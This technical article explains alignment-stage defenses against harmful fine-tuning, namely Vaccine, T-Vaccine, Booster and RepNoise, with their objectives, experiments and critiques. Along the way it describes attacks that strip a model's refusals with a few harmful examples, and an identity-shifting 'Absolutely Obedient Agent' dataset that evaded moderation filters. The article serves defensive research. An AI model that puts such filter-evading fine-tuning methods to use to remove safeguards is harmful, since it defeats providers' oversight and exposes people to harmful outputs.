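# Alignment-Stage Defenses Against Harmful Fine-Tuning That Preserve Downstream Adaptability

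## Harmful fine-tuning and what a defense must preserve

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on data that includes harmful requests paired with harmful answers. This weakens the model's refusals, and a handful of examples can be enough. Alignment-stage defenses change the safety training itself, before any user's data arrives, so that later harmful training does less damage. Vaccine and Booster, which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in 2024, are two such defenses. The hard part is keeping the model able to learn harmless tasks, such as sorting customer emails better, because most people who fine-tune a model do so for tasks like these.

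### The two-stage pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with desired answers. It adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each desired answer, summed over the examples. An example adds almost nothing to the loss if the model assigns its desired answer a probability near one, and adds more as that probability falls.

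Training lowers the loss in small moves called gradient steps. Each step computes the gradient g (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) on a batch of examples and moves the weights w slightly in the opposite direction, to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. One pass through the dataset is an epoch. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

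*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) and *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assume the same two-stage pipeline. In the alignment stage, a provider fine-tunes a pretrained model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. In the second stage, a user uploads task examples, and the provider fine-tunes the aligned model on them and hosts the result for that user. Both stages typically use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same loss. Minimizing that loss makes the answers in the training data more probable, whether they are harmful answers or correct sentiment labels. So if the user's data contains harmful pairs, the second stage removes the model's refusals through the same kind of training that produced them.

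### A few examples are enough

In October 2023, two groups showed that harmful fine-tuning needs very little data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful request-and-answer pairs for less than $0.20. They then tested the model on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% before the attack to 88.8% after it. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps on ten examples, and to 80.3% with fifty examples.

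*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked eight open models from five organizations, using 100 examples and about an hour on one GPU. The models were then tested on 200 questions from categories of harm that the attack data had left out. The original models gave violating answers 0% to 25.5% of the time, while the attacked models did so 98% to 99.5% of the time. No model's average score across six general benchmarks, covering things like factual knowledge, math and reading, fell by more than one percentage point.

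Checking a model's accuracy on the user's task does not reveal that it has become less safe either. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinarily aligned Llama2-7B to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, mixing harmful data into the training set. As the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 20%, the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers rose from 21.9% to 61.7%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed between 91.7% and 93.1%.

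It is less clear whether harmless data does similar damage. Qi and colleagues found that one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues report that clean data did little to break alignment on the three tasks they checked. The kind of data may explain the difference, because Alpaca trains a model to comply with all sorts of open-ended instructions, while a movie-review classifier only has to print a label.

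### Who runs the training

A defender's options depend heavily on who controls the second stage. In a fine-tuning service, the provider controls it. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could choose only the data and the number of epochs, and they never saw the weights. The provider can screen uploads, add safety examples to the user's data, or test the finished model before handing it over.

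Screening fine-tuning data does not reliably stop harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues built an attack set of 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21% of the answers, although GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. They then wrote ten examples with no toxic content that trained the model to adopt the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". None of the filters they tried, including GPT-4, flagged these examples, and the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the highest harmfulness score reached 87.3% after fine-tuning on them. The Booster paper assumes that a provider cannot separate harmful examples from benign ones, which looks too pessimistic for crude attacks but about right for attacks like the obedient agent.

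When a model's weights are open, the attacker runs the training. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call this the white-box setting and point out that the attacker can change the architecture, the loss function, the way the model generates text, or anything else. The defender can act only before release. The main limit on the attacker is money. Rosati and colleagues assume the attacker can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who could wouldn't need the defended one.

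The Vaccine and Booster papers both address the service setting and name OpenAI's fine-tuning interface as the typical case. OpenAI is now phasing out that interface. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had not used it before, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other hosted services give customers more control over training. Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), runs the hardware but lets customers write the training code, including loss functions and training loops, according to VentureBeat. It also works on open-weight models. Simon Willison notes that Thinking Machines presents its own open model, Inkling, mainly as a base for customization on Tinker. A Tinker customer who fine-tunes an open-weight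 model has much of a white-box attacker's freedom, and could get the rest by downloading the weights. A defense that only works when the provider fixes the training recipe therefore applies to fewer cases than it did in 2024.

### Three places to intervene

Researchers sort defenses by when they act, and the sorting in the Booster paper is still in use in 2026.

An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training and nothing after it. Vaccine, for example, trains the model to keep giving safe answers when its hidden activations are disturbed, and Booster trains it so that a gradient step on harmful data lowers the loss on that data by less.

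A fine-tuning-stage defense changes what happens with each user's data. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes dangerous examples from the upload. It computes the weight change that training on each example would cause and checks whether that change points toward or away from safety. Its proxy for safety is how much more likely the model is to begin its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot") than with "Sure". Scoring a dataset this way takes about as much compute as training on it for one epoch.

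A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the model after it has been trained on the user's data. Safe LoRA, which the Booster paper lists in this group, projects the LoRA matrices learned from that data onto a part of weight space associated with safe behavior.

Defending at the alignment stage has several advantages for a provider. The provider can align a model once and reuse it for all its customers, whereas GradShield has to process every upload and Safe LoRA has to process every fine-tuned model. Alignment-stage defenses also need no user data. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues reject several older methods for preventing forgetting because those methods require the user's data during alignment, before there is any user. Fine-tuning itself stays the same, so neither the provider nor the customer has to change a working recipe. With open weights, the alignment stage is the only one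 of the three stages that the defender controls.

The drawback is that the defender must build all of the protection into the model's weights before knowing the task, the harmful data, the learning rate or the length of the training.

### The immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues define criteria for a successful defense. They model an attack as gradient descent on a harmful dataset for up to T steps, where T is the most steps the attacker can run, and they call a model *immunized* if it meets four conditions.

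- **Resistance.** The defender picks a measure of harmfulness f and a highest acceptable level φ. Resistance is strong if f stays at or below φ after any number of harmful training steps. It is weak if the attacker can get past φ but needs many steps to do it, in which case the defender tries to make that number larger than the attacker's budget.
- **Stability.** Before any further training, the immunized model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original did.
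- **Generalization.** The defense holds against harmful data that the defender did not use. In-domain generalization means new examples of the same sort of harm. Cross-domain generalization means a different sort, for instance a defense built on toxic text that also withstands training on harmful question answering.
- **Trainability.** Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset improves the immunized model about as much as it improves the original, in about the same number of steps. Formally, if the immunized model takes t₁ steps and the original t₂ to reach similar performance, then |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε for some small tolerance ε.

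Trainability, the adaptability that alignment-stage defenses have to preserve, is a model's capacity to learn harmless tasks through fine-tuning after release. It differs from stability, which is how well the model performs harmless tasks as released. Rosati and colleagues mention cryptographic schemes that prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. A model locked this way would have strong resistance and perfect stability, but an ordinary user could not fine-tune it for any task.

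Rosati and colleagues list trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can train further is still safe from harmful training. They recommend it because if a defense also blocks harmless training, people with innocent projects will want to break it. Later work treats trainability as a requirement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, define immunization as resisting harmful adaptation while keeping both the model's usefulness and its adaptability to benign tasks.

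Defending against harmful fine-tuning would be much easier if the model did not have to remain trainable on harmless tasks. The defense has to slow down harmful fine-tuning without impeding harmless fine-tuning, even though both use the same loss and the same kind of gradient step, often in a single run on a mixed dataset.

### The common test bed

Most of the experiments on Vaccine, Booster and their relatives share one setup. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. The experimenters mix them into training data for an ordinary task, usually one of four:

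- SST2, which asks whether a movie review is positive or negative;
- AGNEWS, which asks for the topic of a news item;
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems;
- AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

The sample number n is the total number of examples in the mixture, and the harmful ratio p is the share that are harmful. The usual setting is n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, which gives 100 harmful pairs and 900 task examples, but AlpacaEval runs use n = 700 and the Vaccine paper uses n = 5,000 for GSM8K. The standard model is Llama2-7B. The researchers align it themselves, and both stages use LoRA. In the Booster paper, the user's stage lasts 20 epochs with a batch size of ten for the first three tasks, or 2,000 gradient steps at the default n.

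After the second stage, experimenters measure harmful score (HS) and fine-tune accuracy (FA). HS is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a classifier, here the moderation model released with BeaverTails, marks as unsafe. FA is accuracy on held-out examples of the user's task. A good defense has a low HS and a high FA. Other papers, such as GradShield, report attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model answers harmfully according to a judge. Papers normally compare a defense with the SFT baseline, which is the same model aligned by ordinary SFT with no added defense.

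Harmful scores are only comparable within a paper. When the fine-tuning data contains no harmful examples, the SFT baseline on SST2 has a harmful score of 48.6 in the Vaccine paper and 1.3 in the Booster paper, though both use Llama2-7B and the same moderation model.

The setup covers the immunization conditions unevenly. It tests only in-domain generalization. In the Booster paper, the defender and the attacker use different harmful examples from the same distribution. The setup measures trainability by FA at the end of a fixed run, but the trainability condition also concerns how quickly the model learns. A defense that made harmless learning twice as slow could still show full accuracy after 2,000 steps.

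Rosati and colleagues advise testing trainability on tasks that models do badly without training, so that there is something to learn. A Vaccine-aligned model starts with low scores on both SST2 and GSM8K, but GSM8K is probably the better test of whether a defended model can still learn a skill. On SST2, the model goes from 17.6% before the user's fine-tuning to 93.8% after, but some of that gain must come from learning to print the label. SST2 has only two labels, so guessing would get about half of them right, and a score of 17.6% suggests that the model was mostly failing to answer in the expected format. On GSM8K, the same model goes from 2.2% to 20.2%.

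The same evaluation tasks are still used under a different threat model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) still measures trainability by accuracy on SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, but it assumes open weights and an attacker who trains only on harmful data from BeaverTails, with no benign examples mixed in.

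## Vaccine and training against shifts in hidden activations

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with ordinary SFT, then fine-tuned it on SST2 mixed with different shares of harmful data. Higher shares of harmful data increased the model's loss on the safe answers in the alignment dataset and moved its hidden activations on those examples further from where they had been before fine-tuning. The researchers named this movement harmful embedding drift and designed Vaccine to help the model keep giving safe answers despite it.

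### Embedding drift

Llama2-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention module that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The module outputs a vector for every token, and these vectors are the hidden embeddings. To measure drift, Huang and colleagues run the same alignment examples through the aligned and fine-tuned models and take the L2 norm (the ordinary length) of the difference between the two sets of embeddings.

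An attention module can be modeled as a matrix W that maps an input x to Wx. If fine-tuning adds V to W, the output becomes (W + V)x = Wx + Vx, and Vx is the drift. Any training that changes the weights therefore causes some drift, even harmless training. In deeper layers, x also changes because the earlier layers have changed, so drift can accumulate.

The claim that drift destroys refusals rests on a correlation. The Vaccine paper argues that drift and the harmful score rise together as the harmful ratio grows, and that a shifted embedding may no longer encode the right information about the request. Huang and colleagues call this a conjecture in one place and list drift as "the cause of broken alignment" in another. A later survey by the same group, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), calls drift a "plausible reason" for the broken alignment.

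During an attack on the SFT baseline, drift starts to climb at around step 1,000 of 4,000, and the loss on the alignment dataset starts to climb at around step 1,500. This order is some evidence that drift damages alignment, but both increases could also result from the model learning to give harmful answers. The evidence from *Antidote* (2024), a post-fine-tuning defense that prunes weights it identifies as harmful, is ambiguous in a similar way. Pruning lowers drift and makes the model safer, but the lower drift may not be what makes it safer, because pruning changes the weights that produce both.

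### The min-max objective

Vaccine simulates drift during alignment. It adds an artificial shift εₗ to the embedding at each layer l and trains the weights w to produce the safe answers anyway:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σᵢ loss(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) is one of the N pairs in the alignment dataset, a harmful request and its safe answer. The vector ε = (ε₁, …, εₘ) concatenates the shifts for all m layers, and the perturbation intensity ρ caps its Euclidean norm. The inner maximization is over shifts within that cap, to find the one that most increases the loss on the safe answers, and the outer minimization is over weights, to keep the loss low under that shift.

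Finding the exact worst shift would take many passes through the model, so Huang and colleagues approximate. Let gₗ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at layer l. For small shifts, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

loss(ε) ≈ loss(0) + ε₁·g₁ + … + εₘ·gₘ.

The added terms are the dot product of ε with the joined gradient g = (g₁, …, gₘ). A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that maximum when the vectors point the same way. The worst shift of length ρ therefore points along g, which gives each layer

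εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, gₘ)‖,

and the predicted rise in the loss is ρ‖g‖.

Suppose two layers have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), and let ρ = 1. The joined gradient (3, 0, 0, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The shifts are (3, 0)/5 = (0.6, 0) and (0, 4)/5 = (0, 0.8), which together have length 1. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If a shift of length 1 were applied only to the layer with the larger gradient, the predicted rise would be 4.

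The division by the joint norm is easy to get wrong. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine with Booster but divides each layer's gradient by its own norm instead of by the joint norm. In the example, this gives shifts of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a joint length of √2 and a predicted rise of 7. Across 32 layers, the joint length would be √32 ρ, or about 5.7ρ, so the same ρ gives a much stronger perturbation than in the original Vaccine.

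### The training step

Each step of Vaccine runs the model forward and backward twice on the same batch of alignment pairs.

1. Run the batch forward and backward, and record the gradient of the loss with respect to every layer's embedding.
2. Compute the shift εₗ for each layer from the formula above.
3. Run the batch forward again, adding εₗ to the output of layer l along the way, and then backward to get the gradient with respect to the weights.
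4. Update the weights with that gradient and discard the shifts.

The extra pass roughly doubles the time alignment takes. Neither the user's fine-tuning nor the deployed model involves any perturbation.

Huang and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter (a set of added matrices) for each stage. During alignment, they train an adapter on the attention modules with the procedure above, then merge it into the pretrained weights and freeze the result. They then train a new adapter on the user's data. They call this Double-LoRA and also use it for the SFT baseline to make the comparison fair. The alternative, Single-LoRA, is to continue training the alignment adapter on the user's data.

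### Relation to sharpness-aware minimization and latent adversarial training

The two-pass step closely resembles sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general training method that shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. SAM favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Researchers have also used SAM to protect models that have unlearned dangerous knowledge. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a flat region makes it harder for an attacker to train the knowledge back into these models.

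SAM simulates an attacker's fine-tuning more literally than Vaccine does, because SAM and fine-tuning both change weights, while Vaccine shifts activations. But Vaccine is less constrained than a single weight change, which applies to every input. It can choose a new shift for each batch, including shifts that no single weight change would produce across all batches.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is closer still to Vaccine. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturb a model's internal representations to train against failures for which they have no example inputs. They use the method to remove trojans (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off) and to defend against kinds of attack left out of training. Huang and colleagues say that LAT solves exactly the same optimization problem as Vaccine, but that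 it improves the shift over several steps of projected gradient descent, while Vaccine takes one step. They also see LAT as a repair for an already compromised model, while Vaccine acts beforehand. They leave open which choice works better.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted form of LAT that directs the perturbations toward particular harmful behaviors. Vaccine's perturbations are untargeted. They make the safe answer less likely without controlling whether a harmful answer or gibberish becomes more likely instead.

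### Design tests

Random noise could replace the gradient-based shift and save a pass. Huang and colleagues tried Gaussian noise of several strengths on SST2. Noise with variance 0.005 gave a harmful score of 56.0 and a fine-tune accuracy of 73.8, both worse than Vaccine's 49.0 and 93.6 at ρ = 2. Raising the variance to 1 lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6 on a task with two labels, so the model was probably too damaged to answer properly.

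The direction of the shift seems to explain the difference. Llama2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 entries per token. If the noise goes into the embeddings, a variance of 0.005 shifts each token in each layer by about √(4,096 × 0.005) ≈ 4.5, more than twice Vaccine's limit for all the layers together. Almost none of that shift is along the gradient, because two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The noise is therefore large enough to disrupt the model but does little to train it to resist shifts along the gradient.

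The number of adapters matters about as much as the perturbation. On SST2, moving from one adapter to two lowered the harmful score from 58.2 to 55.7 for the SFT baseline and from 55.2 to 48.9 for Vaccine, so ordinary SFT with two adapters did about as well as Vaccine with one. The results on AGNEWS were similar, but on GSM8K the second adapter raised the harmful score, from 70.6 to 77.6 for SFT and from 68.4 to 69.4 for Vaccine. Huang and colleagues don't explain why a second adapter helps on the classification tasks. Perhaps the user's data overwrites safety training more easily when both change the same small matrices.

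Another test is hard to reconcile with the explanation of how Vaccine works. To save time, Huang and colleagues tried perturbing only every τ-th step, with ordinary SFT in between. The harmful score was 50.4 with a perturbation at every step, 51.0 with one every 100 steps, 53.2 with one every 10,000 steps, and 59.2 with none. Their alignment run takes 20,000 steps (2,000 examples for 50 epochs at a batch size of five), so a model perturbed about twice got roughly two thirds of the benefit. Two steps seem too few to teach a model to withstand drift. The paper gives no error bars, and some of the gap may be variation between training runs.

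The curves recorded during an attack fit the intended mechanism better. The Vaccine model drifts less than the SFT baseline, and its loss on the alignment dataset stays low throughout. The smaller drift is a little surprising, because the objective only rewards the model for giving safe answers despite drift and doesn't penalize the drift itself.

### T-Vaccine and the choice of layers

Vaccine perturbs every layer, but Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that perturbing only some layers can work better. They perturbed Llama2-7B from the first layer up to varying depths and attacked the resulting models. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 layers perturbed, and rose to 23.75 with all 32. The gradient of the loss on harmful request-and-answer pairs was also much smaller in the last ten layers than in the first 20. They concluded that the last ten layers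 matter little for safety and that perturbing them does more harm than good.

Their method, T-Vaccine, uses that gradient to choose layers. Every 200 steps it runs a batch of harmful pairs through the model and takes the norm sₗ of the gradient at each layer's embedding. Layer l then gets the sampling probability

pₗ = sₗ / (s₁ + … + sₘ),

so a layer with twice the gradient norm has twice the probability. At each training step T-Vaccine draws eight layers with these probabilities, freezes the rest, and applies Vaccine's two passes to the eight, perturbing and updating only those. Freezing the other layers also saves enough memory to align a 7B model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

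Unlike Vaccine, the method needs harmful answers, although only 200 of them and only to choose layers. It never trains the model against them.

Vaccine's formula gives each layer a share of the perturbation in proportion to its gradient, so Liu and colleagues' description of the perturbation as uniform across layers is a bit misleading. Vaccine takes its gradients from safe answers, while T-Vaccine chooses layers by their gradients on harmful ones. T-Vaccine also concentrates the perturbation, spreading ρ = 3 over eight layers, while the Vaccine model in the same paper spreads ρ = 2 over 32. If all layers had equal gradients, each perturbed layer would get a shift of length 3/√8 ≈ 1.06 under T-Vaccine and 2/√32 ≈ 0.35 under Vaccine.

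The table gives results for Llama2-7B at the usual n = 1,000 and p = 0.1. Each cell shows the harmful score, then the fine-tune accuracy.

| Task | SFT baseline | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 30.9 / 95.0 | 23.8 / 92.0 | 15.0 / 92.4 |
| AGNEWS | 34.1 / 89.2 | 27.5 / 86.4 | 9.6 / 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 69.7 / 17.6 | 34.3 / 14.0 | 18.0 / 14.0 |

T-Vaccine has the lowest harmful score on all three tasks, and its accuracy is about the same as Vaccine's. On SST2 with other models, the size of the gain depends on how much damage the attack does without either defense. Gemma-2-2B's harmful score was 68.3 with SFT, 34.1 with Vaccine and 25.6 with T-Vaccine. Qwen2-7B's was already 2.6 with SFT, so there was almost no room for improvement.

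The hyperparameter tests suggest caution about any single comparison. T-Vaccine's harmful score was 19.8 at ρ = 4, 10.6 at ρ = 5 and 16.6 at ρ = 6. These scores show no trend, and the nine-point difference between the first two is as large as the gap between Vaccine and T-Vaccine on SST2. Using more harmful examples to choose layers didn't lower the score, which was 14.0 with 100 examples, 18.8 with 300 and 16.4 with 600. The consistency of T-Vaccine's advantage over Vaccine across tasks is stronger evidence than its size on any one task.

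It is less clear that T-Vaccine's advantage comes from choosing the right layers, because the method also trains fewer layers at a time and perturbs each of them harder. A version that drew its eight layers uniformly at random would separate these effects, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

### Does tolerance to drift protect refusals?

Vaccine's argument has three steps, each with a weakness. The paper argues that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations, that this shift makes the safe answers less likely, and that a model trained to tolerate shifts will therefore keep refusing.

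The training covers only shifts of length up to ρ, and covers them only approximately because the formula finds the worst shift for a linearized model. A real attack can exceed that length, since each gradient step can move the activations further. Huang and colleagues chose ρ by comparing results for several values, without relating it to the drift they had measured. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a poorly tuned ρ can make the defense fail or training become unstable.

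A second weakness is that the amount of drift is a poor guide to safety. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while holding its activations close to those of the aligned model. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Training on a benign task moved the activations further than this attack did, without making the model harmful.

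Lu and colleagues take this as a refutation of Vaccine, which they class with defenses that constrain drift. Their experiment undermines the conjecture that the size of the drift breaks alignment. It is weaker evidence against the training method, because Vaccine trains the model on shifts in the direction that most reduces the probability of safe answers and does not constrain drift during the user's fine-tuning.

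Other evidence suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its size. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points. Random weight changes that matched the size of the fine-tuning changes in every module raised the rate by 0.3 points in one case and lowered it by 0.3 in another. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked at where in the prompt the change happens. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in eight aligned chat models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on benign data.

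At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. The activations there had moved, but not in a way that affected the probes. The probes' signal did change at the last token before the answer, where a model computes the first word of its reply. The gap between harmful and harmless requests at that token, relative to the spread of the probe's scores, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened and 87% in models that still refused. The activations at this token had moved a long way even in the models that still refused.

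These were benign fine-tunes, and a harmful one may work differently. But if the pattern carries over, the drift measure in the Vaccine paper is too coarse, because it adds up movement in every direction. A small shift that switches off refusal at one token could be hidden by larger shifts that have no effect. Vaccine's perturbation is more targeted, because it follows the gradient toward the shift that most reduces the probability of the safe answer, which could well include the shift that Cao and colleagues found. Random noise failed in the Vaccine paper, which also suggests that the direction of the shift matters.

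The choice of which layer to protect also matters. Lu and colleagues' own defense, which acts during the user's fine-tuning, keeps a model's activations on harmful requests near their original values at a single layer. The harmful score was 76.8 when the defense was applied at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and only 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. They explain that training can rebuild harmful answers in the layers after the protected one. T-Vaccine's results, however, suggested that the last ten layers hardly matter for safety. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different interventions, but an attacker may still be able to use a layer that contributes little to safety in the aligned model.

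Another problem is that Vaccine protects safe answers to the requests in the alignment dataset, which does not ensure safe answers to the unseen requests used to compute the harmful score. At ρ = 2, the model's average loss on the alignment dataset after the attack was 0.0065, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for each token of the safe answers. The same model gave unsafe answers to 49% of unseen harmful requests. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 cut the loss after the attack from 0.0437 to 0.0075, but the harmful score was 54.4 at both settings.

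Before any user fine-tuning, the Vaccine-aligned model already answered 43.8% of unseen harmful requests unsafely, and the attack raised this to 48.2%. Much of Vaccine's advantage over SFT was also present without harmful data. Its harmful score was 6.2 points below the SFT baseline's after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, and 7.0 points below when a tenth of the data was harmful. In this experiment, Vaccine seems to have produced a model that was somewhat safer to begin with but only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

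The reruns by Liu and colleagues are better evidence that Vaccine resists attacks. They used a different alignment dataset, an enriched version of BeaverTails. Both models were almost perfectly safe after clean fine-tuning, with harmful scores of 1.0 for SFT and 1.2 for Vaccine. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the scores rose to 30.9 and 23.8, so Vaccine's whole advantage appeared under attack. Akram and colleagues tried a harsher attack, using 500 harmful examples and no benign data. Their Vaccine-aligned model refused all ten test prompts before the attack and only three afterward. That result can't show how much Vaccine helped, because the test had so few prompts, one run and no undefended model for comparison.

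Vaccine doesn't train on harmful answers, so a provider needs only the safe examples that ordinary alignment already uses. But its objective has no term for how easily later training can make harmful answers more probable. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues move away from drift as the explanation and instead name the harmful perturbation, the weight change from a training step on harmful data, as the root cause. They compared fine-tuning on pure SST2 data with fine-tuning on pure harmful data. The SST2 data didn't lower the loss on harmful answers and had little effect on the harmful score, while the harmful data lowered the loss sharply and broke the alignment.

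## Booster and reducing what a harmful training step gains

Vaccine trains only on safe answers, which don't show how quickly a model would learn harmful ones. Booster (Huang et al., ICLR 2025) therefore adds a second dataset to the alignment stage, made up of harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

### Harmful perturbation

Booster's design comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues compared harmful perturbations, the weight changes from training steps on harmful data, with steps on SST2. The harmful steps also lowered the loss on harmful examples the model had never seen, so what it learned carried over to new requests. The SST2 steps slightly raised the harmful loss.

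The experiment is weak evidence for a "root cause", since training on harmful answers would almost certainly make them more probable. The SST2 result is more informative because it shows that a model can learn at least one harmless task without becoming more likely to give harmful answers. A defense might therefore be able to slow harmful learning without slowing harmless learning. Training on open-ended instruction data could have a different effect, as the Alpaca results of Qi and colleagues suggest.

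Huang and colleagues also suggest an idea for future work. Because the SST2 steps raised the harmful loss slightly, a provider might align a model so that harmless training raises it a lot, which would offset some of the harmful steps in a mixed dataset.

### RepNoise and noisy activations

An earlier alignment-stage defense had already used harmful answers. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training mostly routes around harmful capabilities and leaves them intact. The activations inside an aligned model still carry the information it needs to write a harmful answer, so a little fine-tuning brings the behavior back. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove this information by making the activations on harmful answers look like random noise. It minimizes

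L_stability + a · L_noise − b · L_ascent.

- L_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless answers, which keeps the model capable.
- L_noise is the distance between the model's activations on harmful answers and samples of Gaussian noise.
- L_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises it.

The method measures distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of points by how similar the points are within each set and across the sets. It computes L_noise and L_ascent at every layer, because training could otherwise suppress harmful answers in the last layers and leave the underlying information intact. Each harmful answer is paired with a refusal of the same question, and a mask excludes the tokens that the two examples share, so training scrambles the harmful answer but not the question. The ascent term can grow large enough to outweigh the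 others, so the method takes its logarithm and gives it a weight b of 0.001, compared with 1 for a.

Most of RepNoise's protection comes from its noise term. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with purely harmful data and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. After their weakest attack, with 1,000 examples, the undefended model scored 0.47, a model trained without the noise term scored 0.26, and RepNoise scored 0.08. After the strongest attack, with 10,000 examples and a higher learning rate, the scores were 0.73, 0.77 and 0.12, in the same order. Freezing the first ten layers during RepNoise training removed the protection, while freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. The second result fits T-Vaccine's finding that the last ten layers matter little for safety.

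In these tests, the defender trained on the same harmful examples as the attacker, which is the best case for a defense. RepNoise did about as well in another test with 5,000 unseen examples from BeaverTails. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes RepNoise as complementary to Vaccine because RepNoise targets the representations that drift depends on.

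RepNoise did much worse in the Booster experiments. With the usual mixture of SST2 and 10% harmful data, Huang and colleagues measured harmful scores of 32.1 for RepNoise, 33.7 for the SFT baseline and 8.3 for Booster. They suggest that fine-tuning can reshape the noisy activations into useful ones under some conditions. The two papers also differ in the starting model, the attack data and the metric, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

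### Booster's objective and training step

Booster leaves the activations alone and works on the loss. It minimizes

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ].

- w stands for the weights.
- f(w) is the loss on the alignment dataset, where harmful requests have safe answers.
- h(w) is the loss on the harmful dataset, where they have harmful answers.
- ∇h(w) is the gradient of h and ‖∇h(w)‖ is its length, so dividing one by the other gives a direction of length 1.
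- α is the length of the simulated step, 0.1 by default.
- λ is the strength of the penalty, 5 by default.

The second h in the bracket is the harmful loss after one step of length α toward the harmful answers. The bracket is therefore what an attacker would gain from that step. Booster reduces this gain while also teaching the model the safe answers.

Each training step takes three gradients, where ordinary SFT takes one.

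1. On a batch of alignment pairs, compute ∇f(w).
2. On a batch of harmful pairs, compute ∇h(w).
3. Move the weights temporarily to w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ and compute ∇h(w′) on the same harmful batch.

The method then restores the original weights and updates them with all three gradients:

w ← w − η [ ∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)) ].

On its own, the term −ηλ∇h(w) in this update would train the model to give harmful answers, weighted five times as heavily as the safe ones. The term with ∇h(w′) has the opposite sign and nearly cancels it, so the harmful data affect the weights only through the difference between the two harmful gradients.

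A more obvious design would raise the harmful loss that remains after the simulated step, which is roughly what a method called TAR does. Huang and colleagues first tried a version of this, but the harmful loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering such an objective by making harmful answers less probable. Booster is much less prone to this because the bracketed term in its objective is already close to zero once the harmful loss is locally flat.

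### A penalty on the slope of the harmful loss

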